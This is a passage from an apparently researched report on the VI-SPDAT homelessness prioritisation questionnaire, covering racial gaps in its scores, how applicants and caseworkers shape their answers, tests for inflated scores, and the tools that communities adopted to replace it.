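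- The score understates the need of some groups. To show this, researchers need a measure of need from outside the questionnaire, such as hospital or death records, so that they can compare people of different races who are equally badly off.
- People of colour get less housing because of their scores. This takes records of who got what, and some way to separate the score's influence from everything else that affects an offer, such as a building that only accepts veterans.

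A gap in average scores does not prove that the score understates anyone's need. Poverty and discrimination can make a healthy person homeless, and both affect Black Americans more than white Americans. So in some cities, the white people who become homeless may be sicker on average, in which case an accurate questionnaire would give them higher scores.

### Average scores

The best-known comparison is *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019), produced by the consultancy C4 Innovations. It uses assessments made between 2014 and 2018 in four communities, centred on Portland in Oregon, Roanoke in Virginia, and Seattle and Tacoma in Washington. The pooled figures exclude Tacoma because it used its own variant of the questionnaire.

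Among 18,793 single adults, white people averaged 9.16 points and people of colour 8.71. The gap of about half a point is small compared with the standard deviation of 3.9. A randomly chosen white adult would score higher than a randomly chosen adult of colour about 53% of the time, counting ties as half. The form's cut-off for PSH is 8 points, which 63.4% of white adults and 57.9% of adults of colour reached.

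Wilkey and colleagues mistakenly say that people of colour were 32% less likely to get a high score. Their model gives an odds ratio of 0.76, so the odds of a high score were 24% lower for people of colour. The 32% comes from dividing 1 by 0.76, and is how much higher the odds were for white people. When an outcome is common, odds also make a difference look larger than a comparison of shares does. Here, 57.9% of people of colour got a high score, a share about 9% lower than the 63.4% for white people.

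The category "people of colour" also hides large differences:

| Group | Adults | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Native American or Alaska Native | 949 | 10.83 |
| White | 9,815 | 9.16 |
| More than one race | 833 | 9.01 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 392 | 8.66 |
| Black | 6,431 | 8.39 |
| Asian | 373 | 8.07 |

Black adults scored 0.77 points below white adults, a larger gap than the headline figure, while Native Americans scored well above everyone else. The odds ratio for a high score also varied by place: 0.84 around Portland, 0.79 around Seattle and 0.53 around Roanoke.

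For 6,065 families, the researchers found no statistically significant link between race and score band. The share scoring 8 or more was 55.5% among white families and 53.0% among families of colour. This result does not rule out a gap. Families of colour had lower odds of a high score in each of the three communities, and the difference was statistically significant around Seattle. The researchers applied the single adults' cut-offs to every family because most communities had used the single adults' form.

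*L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023), by journalists at The Markup, found a similar pattern in a much larger set of records, more than 130,000 surveys from the Los Angeles area going back to 2016. White people were in the highest priority group more often than Black people in every year. In 2021, 39% of white, 35% of Latino and 33% of Black people aged 25 and over were in that group. Among younger people, who answer a different version of the questionnaire, the shares were 67%, 56% and 46%.

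Courtney Cronley, a social work researcher, studied race and gender together in the scores of more than 1,300 adults in a mid-sized south-eastern city. According to her summary, Homeless Hub's *Racial and Gender Bias in the VI-SPDAT* (2021), white women scored highest, followed by white men, Black women and Black men. Gender did not predict the total score after she controlled for the other factors. She writes in one line that being Black predicted *higher* scores, but this is presumably a slip, since it contradicts both the order of the four groups and her conclusion.

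Two studies from Charlotte, North Carolina, found gaps of different sizes. Priester, Lane and colleagues (2021), in *Homelessness, Racial Equity, and the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)*, used the city's list of chronically homeless people from 2015 to 2018. Among the 1,563 people with scores, people of colour averaged 8.9 and white people 10.0. Charlotte gave priority for permanent supportive housing to people who scored about 10 or more. In the study, 60% of white people scored that high, compared with 45% of people of colour.

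*Racial Equity Analysis* (Priester, Bell and colleagues, 2024) used the city's homelessness database from 2016 to 2021. It matched Black people with white people who had similar characteristics, and still found that Black people scored 0.50 points lower. Nearly all of that gap came from two of the form's four domains, risks (0.18 points) and wellness (0.30). The two studies cover overlapping years in one city, so they are not independent. But the second makes a fairer comparison, because matching removes some of the other differences between the groups.

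### Does the score understate some people's need?

Psychologists have a standard way to look for unfair questions. A question shows *differential item functioning* when people with equal need but from different groups answer it differently. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people all have equally severe depression, and 60 of the white people but only 45 of the Black people report a mental health problem. The question then undercounts depression among the Black people. In a regression, this looks like

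log odds of a yes = a + b × need + c × group

where "group" is 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other. If c is zero, people with equal need are equally likely to answer yes. If it isn't, the question works differently for the two groups.

Rehn ran such tests on the four SPDAT tools in his study of 57,767 Utah records. He found consistently lower scores for people of colour, men, older adults and veterans than for white people, women, younger adults and non-veterans. He reports the direction of these differences but not how large they are for each question, so a community can't use his results to decide which questions to change.

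The test can detect a question that is out of line with the others, but it can also miss underreporting that is the same across all of them. Researchers can't observe need directly, so they usually use a person's total score on the questionnaire instead. If Black people underreport their problems on every question, their totals fall too, and the test compares them with white people who are less ill than they are.

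Rehn therefore also looked at what happened to people. People of colour had one of the highest rates of return to shelter when they got no housing, despite their lower scores. This is better evidence, since shelter records don't depend on what people told an interviewer. But the records leave out people who end up sleeping in a car or on a cousin's sofa, who may be just as badly off.

The most direct test so far comes from Los Angeles. *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (CESTTRR, 2023) linked 71,747 assessments from 2015 to 2018 to county records and checked whether each person came to harm within two years. Harm meant a visit or admission to a county hospital, a psychiatric crisis episode, a jail booking or probation, a diagnosed substance use disorder, or death. The score's AUC for this outcome was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

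The researchers then measured how far the score had underrated the people who did come to harm. They used the generalised false negative rate, which is the average of 1 − p among those people, where p is the predicted chance of harm. The rate was about 54% for white, 57% for Latino and 60% for Black people. If the team turned scores into chances by dividing them by the maximum of 17, the gap of 5.9 percentage points between Black and white people equals one point on the VI-SPDAT. The rate was 60.8% for Black men, 58.3% for Black women, 54.2% for white men and 53.7% for white women, which matches the order of scores in Cronley's city.

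Black people in the data got permanent housing more often than others, which could have distorted these figures. The team therefore estimated what the Black–white gap would have been without the housing. It was between 5.8 and 6.1 points, whether they assumed that housing had no effect, a small effect or a large one.

I would put more weight on a different problem, the definition of harm.

The county's records count a night in jail as harm. If police arrest Black homeless people for things they overlook in white people, the harmed group will include more Black people who were not especially ill, and their low scores may have accurately reflected their health. Jail weighed heavily in the first scoring rule the team fitted to these data, which gave 14 points for having been detained for more than 24 hours and between one and three for other questions. The records may also miss harm, because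 a seriously ill person who never goes to a county hospital may not appear in them at all.

Lower risk among Black people is still unlikely to explain the whole gap in Los Angeles. An AUC of 0.54 means that people who came to harm scored only about half a point higher than people who did not, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves with a spread like the one Wilkey and colleagues found. The score is so weakly related to this kind of risk that even a large difference in risk between Black people and other groups would barely change their average scores.

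A questionnaire can work the same way across racial groups and still measure vulnerability poorly. Fackler, Cronley and King (2026), in *An Examination of the Measurement Invariance and Construct Validity of the Housing Prioritization Tool*, studied one of the VI-SPDAT's successors with 1,180 adults in a Midwestern county. They found that its questions worked alike for the two racial groups they compared, though not for men and women. But questions meant to measure the same thing did not agree well enough with one another.

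### Which questions produce the gap?

Wilkey and colleagues compared how often people got each point. The table gives the odds for single adults of colour relative to white single adults, so a figure below 1 means white people got the point more often.

| Point | Odds ratio | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Substance use | 0.62 | Yes |
| Mental health | 0.67 | Yes |
| Emergency service use | 0.75 | Yes |
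| Risk of harm | 0.77 | Yes |
| Risk of exploitation | 0.77 | Yes |
| Physical health | 0.77 | No |
| Medication | 0.79 | Yes |
| Legal issues | 0.82 | Yes |
| Money management | 0.82 | Yes |
| Homelessness caused by abuse or trauma | 0.90 | No |
| Homelessness caused by relationships | 0.91 | No |
| No fulfilling activities | 1.11 | Yes |
| Unable to meet basic needs | 1.15 | Yes |
| Sleeping outside the shelter system | 1.25 | Yes |

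We can't tell from these figures why the answers differ, because the researchers had no separate measure of how ill or endangered each person was. An odds ratio of 0.67 for mental health could mean that people of colour had fewer mental health problems, that fewer of them had a diagnosis, or that fewer were willing to mention one.

Wilkey and colleagues also report that most points predicted a high total more strongly for white people. Sleeping outdoors, for instance, multiplied the odds of scoring 8 or more by 4.3 for white adults and 2.9 for adults of colour. They treat this as a sign of unfairness, but it is weak evidence. The form adds one point for sleeping outdoors regardless of race, so the ratios can differ only because the two groups differ in their other answers. The margins of error for the two ratios also overlap.

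A person usually needs some access to care to earn the points for emergency service use and medication. Cronley found that white women reported more emergency-room visits and more use of formal healthcare than Black women, which fits the odds ratios of 0.75 and 0.79. Unequal access to care is a plausible explanation for those ratios, but none of these studies tested it by comparing people with the same illness and different access.

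An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Angela and Denise are both 50 and have slept in the same park for 14 months. Both have heart failure and severe depression. Angela's doctor diagnosed both conditions and prescribed tablets, which she has stopped taking. One night an ambulance took her to the emergency room and the hospital admitted her, and she has since called a crisis line. Denise has been just as ill, but she has no doctor and stayed in her tent. She knows something is wrong with her heart, but nobody has told her she has depression.

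| Point | Angela | Denise |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeps outdoors | 1 | 1 |
| Homeless for a year or more | 1 | 1 |
| Emergency service use | 1 | 0 |
| Owes money | 1 | 1 |
| No fulfilling activities | 1 | 1 |
| Physical health | 1 | 1 |
| Mental health | 1 | 0 |
| Medication | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **5** |

The form recommends assessing Angela for permanent supportive housing and Denise for rapid re-housing. If both had also lost a home through drinking, the gap would grow to four points, because only Angela would get the extra point for tri-morbidity. Most pairs won't differ on all of these questions, so the average gaps are closer to half a point or a point.

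In Los Angeles, case managers ask the questions aloud and are instructed not to volunteer that the answers produce a score, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023). Clients must therefore decide whether to tell a near-stranger about drug use or a psychiatric history without knowing that answering yes could help them. Dennis Culhane, a professor of social policy, told The Markup that stigmatising questions may make Black people more hesitant to describe their history with doctors or police.

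Chantel Jones, a Black woman who lived in a shelter on Skid Row, at first scored too low for housing. A couple of years later she took the survey again with a case manager she trusted more, and said more about her drinking and mental health. Her score rose, and about a year later she moved into a studio flat. Her case shows how much trust can affect a score, but white clients also withhold information. For this to explain a racial gap, Black clients would have to withhold more than white clients do, and testing that would require comparing answers with medical records separately by race.

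Staff also suspect racial bias. CESTTRR surveyed 45 workers at 18 Los Angeles agencies in 2020, and 52% named clients' trust as a serious challenge, while 27% named a difference in race between worker and client. Only 6% thought the questionnaire worked "very well" for Black clients, but only 13% thought so for white clients, so the answers reflect a general lack of confidence in the tool more than a concern about race.

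Black people may score lower because they distrust officials. Several points depend on admitting to something illegal, such as selling medication or exchanging sex for money. Cronley found that white women were more likely than Black women to report risky behaviour such as survival sex, and suggests that discriminatory policing makes Black women reluctant to report it. This theory doesn't easily explain why Native Americans score high, since they have at least as much reason to distrust officials. The emergency services question also counts police contact, so if police stop Black people more often, it should give them more points, unless they leave those stops out or use the other services much less.

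*Trauma and relationships.* In Cronley's data, white people were one and a half times as likely as Black people to report that trauma had caused their homelessness, although Black and white women had similarly high odds. Wilkey and colleagues found a smaller difference that could be due to chance. They also suggest that Black people may be less willing to blame relatives for an eviction, and that women of colour underreport domestic violence. But the relationships question showed no clear racial difference either. Each question is worth only one point, so neither can explain much of the gap.

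Cronley objects that the questionnaire's main items reflect the lives of people, mostly men, who sleep outside in northern climates. But people of colour in the C4 data were more likely to get the point for the question about where a person sleeps, so removing that question would probably widen the racial gap in scores.

### Who gets housing?

A small difference in average scores can become a large one among the highest scorers, who get priority for scarce homes. Staff who match people to flats in central Los Angeles told The Markup that they start with people who scored 17, 16 and 15. The next table uses bell curves based on the averages and spreads of scores for Black and white adults in the C4 data. The curves are only approximate. They put 67% of white adults at 8 or more, when the true figure was 63%.

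| Score needed | White adults | Black adults | Black adults' chance compared with white adults' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 67% | 59% | 11% lower |
| 13 or more | 19% | 14% | 26% lower |
| 15 or more | 8% | 6% | 33% lower |

If a community had very few homes and housed people strictly by score, a gap of 0.77 points could cut a Black adult's chance of an offer by about a third. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that Los Angeles's homeless services authority has moved away from strict ranking and now uses the score to determine eligibility rather than priority. The racial gap therefore matters more there near the eligibility threshold than among the highest scores.

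The evidence from actual placements is mixed. In the earlier Charlotte study, 49% of people of colour and 58% of white people went into PSH. The counts imply that these are shares of about 770 people, presumably those who got some kind of housing. The gap is consistent with lower scores leading to less PSH, but the researchers did not compare people of different races who had the same score, so something else may have contributed. Local agencies had pushed for a way to challenge scores, and the researchers think the gap might have been wider without it.

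Other findings point the opposite way. A 2018 report by the Los Angeles authority, cited by The Markup, found Black people slightly overrepresented and Latino people slightly underrepresented in permanent housing programmes, relative to their shares of the homeless population. In the later Charlotte study, Black people were less likely than white people to leave for a temporary place or an institution rather than a permanent home, even though their scores more often pointed to rapid rehousing or ordinary affordable housing than to permanent supportive housing.

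These results can all be true, because "permanent housing" includes RRH as well as PSH, and the Los Angeles figures that The Markup received also counted people who found a home on their own. A Black client with a score of 7 who gets a year of rent assistance and a white client with a score of 8 who gets PSH both count as successes in these data. Figures on exits also leave out people who are still waiting. To find out whether the score itself reduces Black people's chances of getting housing, researchers would need to follow everyone on a waiting list, record each offer by type, and compare the outcomes with those a different scoring rule would have produced.

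### OrgCode's reply and fair housing law

OrgCode conceded in 2021 that it had never designed the VI-SPDAT with racial or gender equity in mind, and said its critics were right about this. It also admitted that the trauma question may not have been the best one to ask, or phrased in the best way, although experts on trauma had helped to write it. It added that answers are affected by inequities in other systems, by where and when the interview takes place, and by who conducts it. Wilkey and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on the interviewers, the setting or how well the client knew the worker. Their records also predate version 3, so their results may not apply to it.

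OrgCode was less accommodating about the remedy. It said that each time it tried to make race or gender a factor in the triage, it was advised that this would violate fair housing law. It also said that many critics ignored or oversimplified this problem. If that advice was right, a community cannot legally add a point to someone's score for being Black.

But fair housing law also gives communities a reason to fix the questionnaire. HUD's 2017 notice on coordinated entry, which Wilkey and colleagues quote, prohibits communities from using an assessment tool that would discriminate by race. A community can change its questions or their weights without asking about race. The Los Angeles team cut the Black–white gap in its measure from 5.9 to 0.7 percentage points with a 19-question form that gives no points for race. The team did use race to derive the weights, adjusting the underlying data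 until the gap shrank. OrgCode does not address that method in its reply, and whether the law allows it is a separate question from whether a form may award points for race.

OrgCode stopped supporting version 2 and left others to find a replacement, but agencies kept using the questionnaire. KFF Health News reported an estimate that two-thirds of homeless agencies were still using it after researchers had found that it favoured white people.

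## How do applicants and staff influence the score?

A VI-SPDAT score depends on what the applicant chooses to tell and what the interviewer writes down, and both may know that the answers can affect whether the applicant gets housing. No published study appears to have measured how often either of them distorts the answers, but interviews and surveys show that it happens, sometimes raising the score and sometimes lowering it. Applicants probably leave things out more often than they make them up.

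### What each side stands to gain

Applicants want a high score, but they often have good reasons not to give the answers that produce one. Several points depend on admitting to drug use, mental illness or something illegal, and the interviewer may work for the shelter where the applicant sleeps. Minnesota Housing, the state's housing finance agency, has published comments from an undated survey of 286 people involved in coordinated entry, 123 of them assessors. One respondent wrote that clients had learned they could be thrown out of a shelter or lose their children if they admitted using drugs. Another thought people treated the questionnaire like a job interview and tried to look like good tenants, which gave them very low scores.

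A caseworker sees a client's distress up close but doesn't know the person who would lose a place in the queue. Adding a point to the client's score has little downside for the caseworker, so it is tempting. Caseworkers would be similarly tempted to overstate a client's needs in written case notes if a language model ranked people by them.

Housing providers have a different interest. Brown, Fyall and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 recently housed tenants, 27 frontline staff and 11 policy leaders in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, for *A Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System*. Providers there said their funding depended on filling units quickly and keeping tenants. That gives them a reason to prefer people who will pay the rent and cause no trouble, but coordinated entry sends them the opposite kind of tenant.

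An agency can't easily lower a difficult applicant's score, though it can turn down the referral. But an applicant who scores high and has modest needs suits the agency very well. An inflated score can therefore please the applicant, the caseworker and the agency, while the next person on the list loses out. In King County, one policy leader thought new tenants' questions about parking and Wi-Fi showed that they were less vulnerable than the people the programme usually housed. One tenant, the only resident under 40 in the building, knew at least ten people at a previous facility who seemed to need the place more. Inflated scores could explain both accounts, but so could honest scoring mistakes.

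### Why a point matters most near the cut-off

The temptation to inflate a score is greatest for someone like Walter, the invented client with 7 points. In Petry and colleagues' 16 communities, people with an 8 were far more likely to go into PSH than people with a 7. One extra tick from his caseworker could therefore help him more than it would at 3 points, where it would only make him eligible for an RRH assessment, or at 12, where he would already be well above the line.

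The score a client needs in practice can be higher than the cut-off on the form. Where homes are very scarce and go to the highest scorers first, a client with an 8 may wait for years, so caseworkers have a reason to push for every point they can get. Los Angeles used to work this way, but it now lets staff prioritise anyone with a score of 8 or above, depending on other factors, according to The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024). This should give caseworkers less reason to turn a 12 into a 16 and more reason to turn a 7 into an 8.

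### What applicants and staff report

In the clearest account of coaching, an assessor told a King County tenant that a score of 16 or 17 gave a good chance of housing and a lower score did not, and the tenant answered with that in mind. Staff and tenants also described assessors who repeated the interview until a client scored high enough for priority. A couple of tenants thought their case managers had changed their scores. Several other tenants knew that a high score would help them but said they had not exaggerated.

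These accounts are good evidence that coaching happens, but not of how common it is. Brown and colleagues chose participants for variety rather than at random, and all the tenants had found a home through the system, so people who told the truth and were still waiting couldn't take part. Molly Brown's earlier study in the Midwest suggested that staff misreporting might explain unstable scores, but it did not test that explanation.

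A Los Angeles matcher told The Markup that some case managers were "notorious for everybody on their caseload being a 17". She may have been exaggerating, but if she meant this literally, it would be strong evidence that answers were made up. To score 17 on version 2, a client must be 60 or over and meet every other condition on the form, and hardly any caseload could consist entirely of such people.

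Applicants are more often reported to hide problems than to exaggerate them. In the Minnesota survey, respondents made 110 complaints about inaccurate scores or referrals, and in 29 of these they blamed dishonesty, lack of trust or embarrassment. Most of the printed comments from this group describe people hiding problems. However, one respondent saw a client at the Dorothy Day homeless centre teaching two others how to score higher. Another feared that some clients over-reported to get a faster referral, but added that most were fairly honest. King's comparison with medical records in Travis County also suggests that under-reporting is more common, but it covered only health and could not detect answers that staff changed to help a client.

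People also withhold information when no score is at stake. For *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 31 workers in Toronto, which doesn't use the VI-SPDAT, and watched 21 at work for about 60 hours. One client arrived at a shelter straight from hospital, weak and struggling with the stairs, and told the worker he had no medical problems. The worker respected his choice and recorded none, leaving the matter to a housing worker who would have time to get to know him. Some shelters held intake interviews in a dining hall or by the entrance, where other residents could overhear.

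Applicants can also give false answers out of frustration. A white man in Toronto who was angry at the questions told a worker that he was Black, and staff there must record what clients tell them. He does not seem to have been trying to gain anything, but the city can give some groups priority for housing, so a false answer about race could affect who gets help.

### When does helping become coaching?

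A Minnesota assessor described interviewing clients they also worked with as a case manager. Sometimes a client answered no when the assessor knew from the client's history that the answer should be yes, and the assessor was unsure how far to steer the client. Another respondent admitted to filling in the form mostly from observation and said this broke the rules.

The rules give staff some room to correct answers. According to OrgCode's *VI-SPDAT*, an undated blog post about misuse of the tool, interviewers using version 2 may follow up on an answer using observation, documents and, with consent, what other professionals know, whereas version 1 allowed only the questions as written. Washoe County's *Northern Nevada Community Housing Assessment Tools (CHAT) Do's and Don'ts Guide* (2024), written for a different questionnaire, tells staff to build trust before the interview but not to prompt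 clients towards a particular response.

Suppose Walter's caseworker asks whether he has had any contact with the police, and he remembers the officer at the bench. Adding that contact is a correction, because it happened and the form counts it. If she tells him that he needs one more contact and waits for him to think of one, she is coaching him, even if his answer is true. If she writes down a fourth contact without asking, she has made it up. All three produce a score of 8, and the database would not show which one happened.

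Staff who influence scores often think of it as correcting them. *Playing God* (Koumoundouros, Petry and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews conducted in 2021 with 20 workers in Los Angeles, who struggled with how to make scores reflect their clients' real vulnerability. Karusala and colleagues, cited by Moon and colleagues, found in interviews that workers sometimes reassessed clients whose scores seemed wrong in order to justify a match they already favoured. Reassessment could make scores more accurate, because caseworkers know things the questionnaire misses, but it helps only clients whose caseworkers know them well and are willing to push for a different score.

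### Asking again

Repeat interviews can raise a score even if everyone is honest. Scores vary by chance, so a client who can ask for another interview after a low score, and stop after a high one, will tend to end up with a score that is too high. The next table uses the error of about 1.5 points from the Charlotte data and assumes that errors in different interviews are unrelated.

| True score | Chance of reaching 8 in one interview | Within two | Within three |
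|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 6 | 16% | 30% | 42% |
| 7 | 37% | 61% | 75% |

If Walter's true score is 7, three interviews double his chance of reaching 8. The effect is probably smaller when the same worker repeats the interview, because the errors are likely to be similar.

Local rules on repeating the assessment differ a great deal. OrgCode wants one VI-SPDAT per household unless the household's circumstances change greatly or it becomes homeless again after getting housing. *Coordinated Entry Assessor Workflow* (2022), a guide hosted by the HMIS vendor Bitfocus, bars a new assessment for 365 days unless there is a significant change. The State of Indiana's *How to Guide for Updating VI-SPDAT Assessments Older than 90 Days* (2022) requires a new one once a client has been in coordinated entry for 90 days. In Los Angeles, people who know about the score and think theirs is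 too low can ask for another survey.

Indiana's rule may be the fairest of these, because it gives everyone a new score, including people who were already above the line. Reassessment on request favours people who know they can ask. A ban on repeat assessments prevents this, but it would also have kept Chantel Jones at the low score she got before she trusted her case manager.

### How to test for inflated scores

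Economists look for this kind of manipulation with a bunching test, which they also use to detect people reporting incomes just below a tax threshold. Without manipulation, the number of people at each score should change fairly smoothly from one score to the next. If staff push people over a cut-off of 8, there will be too few 7s and too many 8s.

A researcher would need the total from every completed interview, including those of people who never got housing, and the cut-off in force on each date. The researcher fits a smooth curve to the counts well away from the cut-off, uses it to estimate how many people should have each score near the cut-off, and compares this with the actual counts. The numbers here are invented:

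| Score | Expected from the curve | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 900 | 890 | −10 |
| 6 | 960 | 900 | −60 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 780 | −220 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 1,260 | +260 |
| 9 | 960 | 980 | +20 |
| 10 | 900 | 910 | +10 |

Chance would usually shift a count of 1,000 by about 30, so a shortfall of 220 is far too large to be due to chance. The surplus of 260 suggests that about a fifth of the people with an 8 would otherwise have scored lower.

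A shortage of 7s and an excess of 8s would not prove that anyone lied. Reassessment on request produces the same pattern, so the researcher should also run the test on first interviews alone. Some King County staff had lost the motivation to assess clients who would not score high enough. If they abandoned those interviews partway, 7s would be missing from the database without any 8s being false. The form's extra point for tri-morbidity can also make the distribution of scores uneven.

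A change in the cut-off would help distinguish these explanations. If Los Angeles scores began to cluster at 8 only after the city made 8 the threshold, the way the form adds up points could not be the cause, because the form had not changed. Comparing interviewers would also help, because a surplus that came mostly from a few of them would suggest coaching or invented answers, although those interviewers might instead be the most skilled at getting people to talk.

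The test misses a case manager who gives everyone a very high score, because those scores cluster at the top of the scale rather than at 8. A surplus at 8 shows only that something moved people up. To find out whether they belonged there, researchers would have to compare them with people at 7 and 9 using hospital or other outside records.

The Markup's online repository, *Los Angeles's Homelessness Scoring System*, contains the data and code behind its investigation and might allow a first attempt. Petry and colleagues' published counts are less suitable because they cover only people who left homelessness, so a surplus of scores of 8 could just reflect who got housed.

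Their results contain one hint about who gets the extra points. Among people in RRH, those with an 8 returned to homelessness far more often than those with a 7. If staff had raised scores without regard to need, many of the 8s would really have been 7s, and the two groups should have returned at more similar rates. The sharp rise fits better with caseworkers raising the scores of clients they knew to be in the most trouble. Differences between the 16 communities could also have caused it.

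### Should the score be secret?

Los Angeles gave its case managers a 35-page packet with the instruction "DO NOT VOLUNTEER THE SCORE OR THE SCORING PROCESS". The stated purpose was to avoid alienating people by treating them as numbers. Secrecy could also discourage applicants from gaming the score, and some workers see it that way. A Minnesota respondent found it hard to be open about the VI-SPDAT, because telling people that those with the most points get referred encourages them to give answers that raise their score.

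Secrecy is a weak defence because anyone can find the form online, staff know how it works, and clients teach one another. It mostly keeps the rules from people with no friends in the system and no experienced caseworker, who are often the people the score is meant to identify.

Applicants who don't know how their answers will be used may hide the problems the questionnaire is meant to record, because they wrongly guess that admitting to them will hurt their chance of housing. One King County tenant could not tell whether admitting to problems would improve that chance or make them look too difficult to house.

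Applicants also need to know their score to correct it. Jones asked her case manager why hers was too low, and he didn't know. In Minnesota, an assessor found that the database kept replacing a woman's new answer with one from her previous assessment, which delayed her housing by nine months. She might have spotted the error much sooner if she could have seen her recorded answers.

A community could tell every applicant before the interview that serious problems raise their priority, without explaining how many points each answer is worth. Afterwards it could show them their answers and score and let them correct mistakes. Some people would exaggerate. Asking for evidence would limit that, but it would be hard on people like Denise, who is very ill and has no doctor to confirm it. For most of the form, having a second worker review the answers would be fairer than requiring documents. Openness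 would probably still cause more exaggeration than secrecy does, but everyone would have the same information.

### Overriding the score openly

Staff who think a score is wrong can ask for an exception instead of changing the score. Hazel Lopez, who directs coordinated entry at the Los Angeles non-profit The People Concern, described a client with terminal cancer who might not have scored high because they had not been homeless for long. In such cases her organisation asks the city's homeless services authority for an exception. The score stays the same, and someone else can judge the reason for the exception. If a caseworker instead adds four points to the form, nobody else can examine the reason, even if it is equally good.

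Case conferencing is supposed to provide this kind of open judgement, and many people in King County preferred it to ranking by score alone. But it also favoured clients with good advocates. Clients could not attend the meetings, which were weekly and usually lasted more than two hours, so those whose case managers could not attend were at a disadvantage. New staff and people who spoke English as a second language sometimes found it hard to argue for their clients.

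The best quantitative evidence on caseworkers' judgement comes from before the VI-SPDAT. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) studied records from St. Louis, Missouri, for 2007 to 2014, when caseworkers assigned help without a formula. It fitted short decision trees, with at most four levels of yes-or-no questions about things like age, income and calls to a hotline, to predict what help each household would get. The trees were right for 9,481 of 12,546 households, and the paper treated the other 3,065 as cases where a caseworker had used discretion.

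The researchers examined 688 households that the trees predicted would get emergency shelter but that got transitional housing, which is more intensive help, and 749 that were predicted to get transitional housing but got shelter. They used the available records to approximate each household's VI-SPDAT score. Both groups were less vulnerable than randomly chosen households with the same prediction. The researchers also estimated each household's benefit, meaning how much transitional housing, rather than shelter, would lower its chance of returning.

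The households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing had a higher expected benefit than a random group would have had. Those they moved down to shelter gave up about as much as a random group would have. So caseworkers seem to have been good at spotting people who would gain from more help, even though they had no estimates of that benefit.

St. Louis did not rank applicants by need at the time, so the study does not show what happens when caseworkers override such a ranking. "Discretion" in the study means departing from a simple rule that the researchers inferred from the caseworkers' own habits. Pokharel and colleagues also found that a more complex model predicted the decisions very well, with AUCs of about 0.94 for both kinds of help. They concluded that caseworkers were consistent, but a caseworker who always favoured one group would also be consistent. The benefit estimates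 come from the same line of work as Kube and colleagues' and have the same weakness, because caseworkers may have acted on information missing from the records.

If the finding holds, caseworkers would favour Carl, who would gain more from the flat, over Ruth, who is at greater risk. Someone who thinks housing should go to the most vulnerable might see that as picking the easy cases. A community can debate this choice only if it keeps the original score, the override and the reason for it, and then tracks what happens both to the people staff moved up and to those they passed over.

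## What did communities put in its place?

OrgCode announced the end of the VI-SPDAT in December 2020 but asked communities to keep using it for the time being. In *The Time Seems Right*, it estimated that a successor would take a year or two. The firm warned that so many communities had built the score into their databases and procedures that the system might come to "a grinding halt" if they all stopped using it at once. It offered staff time and some money towards a new tool that many organisations would design together.

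By early 2021, OrgCode had dropped that plan. It had learned that others were already working on replacements, and it said it would not develop one itself. It ended support for versions 1 and 2 and promised to support version 3 until 2022. The firm had considered retiring the tool in 2019, but advisers feared that doing so would destabilise local systems and urged against it. It released version 3 instead, but few communities had switched to it by autumn 2020.

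Communities could keep using the questionnaire after support for it ended, and no federal rule required a particular one. Each community therefore decided whether and when to stop.

### How quickly communities stopped

Hennepin County, Minnesota, which includes Minneapolis, dropped the questionnaire nine months before OrgCode's announcement. Its coordinated entry committees voted to do so on 3 March 2020, and assessors stopped using it on 23 March. Hennepin County (2020) cited the C4 study of racial gaps in scores and a concern that the questions were needlessly traumatic.

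The county could move so fast because it used facts it already recorded instead of writing a new questionnaire. It took the score off the priority list and sorted people first by disability, then by chronic homelessness, then by the number of months homeless. Each criterion matters only when people tie on the one before, so a person with a disability who has been homeless for two months comes ahead of someone without one who has been homeless for three years. Anyone can check the order, and nobody has to discuss drugs or abuse to get a place in it. But the order barely reflects how ill a person is. If the county wants a diagnosis as proof of disability, someone like Denise, who has no doctor, could still end up low on the list.

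The Ohio Balance of State Continuum of Care took much longer. Its *Common Assessment Tool Transition Announcement* (2025) retired the VI-SPDAT on 3 June 2025, more than four years after OrgCode's post. The new Housing Assessment and Resource Prioritization (HARP) tool is supposed to be more "person-centered" and more useful for deciding who gets help, but the announcement cites no test of either claim. People with a VI-SPDAT score less than a year old keep it until their next reassessment, so for up to a year, clients with scores from two forms compete on one list. Staff get an aid for comparing the two scores. A reliable comparison would require giving both forms to the same people, or at least to similar groups.

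In San Diego, the VI-SPDAT questionnaire is the last step of a longer process, according to *VI-SPDAT Messaging*, an undated staff guide from the Regional Task Force on Homelessness. Workers first look for other ways out of homelessness, such as a stay with relatives. Shelters wait 14 to 30 days before giving the questionnaire, partly so that people have time to find their own solution. Napa County, California, uses the VI-SPDAT as its initial assessment, according to an undated guide hosted by Bitfocus.

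San Francisco has its own interview, the Housing Primary Assessment, which, like the VI-SPDAT, produces a score used to decide what type of help people get. It covers how long people have been homeless, their vulnerability and their barriers to housing. According to the city's homelessness department, people who score high enough are referred to PSH or RRH, and the rest get help with things like moving costs or relocation (San Francisco HSH, 2026).

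In 2022, Oregon's Balance of State Continuum of Care wrote a new tool designed to be more equitable. HRAC, a homelessness research centre at Portland State University, has since analysed the tool and the scores it produces. The project summary lists the work as complete but doesn't report the findings.

### How Los Angeles rebuilt its questionnaire

Los Angeles went further than Hennepin or Ohio by checking its new scoring against what later happened to people. In 2021, the CESTTRR team, mostly from two local universities, asked two groups of community partners which of five outcomes the score should predict. One was an advisory board of 20 people, most of whom had been homeless, and the other was a planning group of officials and funders. The outcomes were harm recorded by county agencies, long-term homelessness, new contact with street outreach, a return from housing to homeless services,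 and death.

The original Vulnerability Index was meant to predict death. But the Los Angeles records included only some deaths, and the people who had died were much more likely to be white than current clients were. A score fitted to those deaths might have favoured white people. The team instead chose to predict harms in the county's records, ranging from hospital visits and jail to death.

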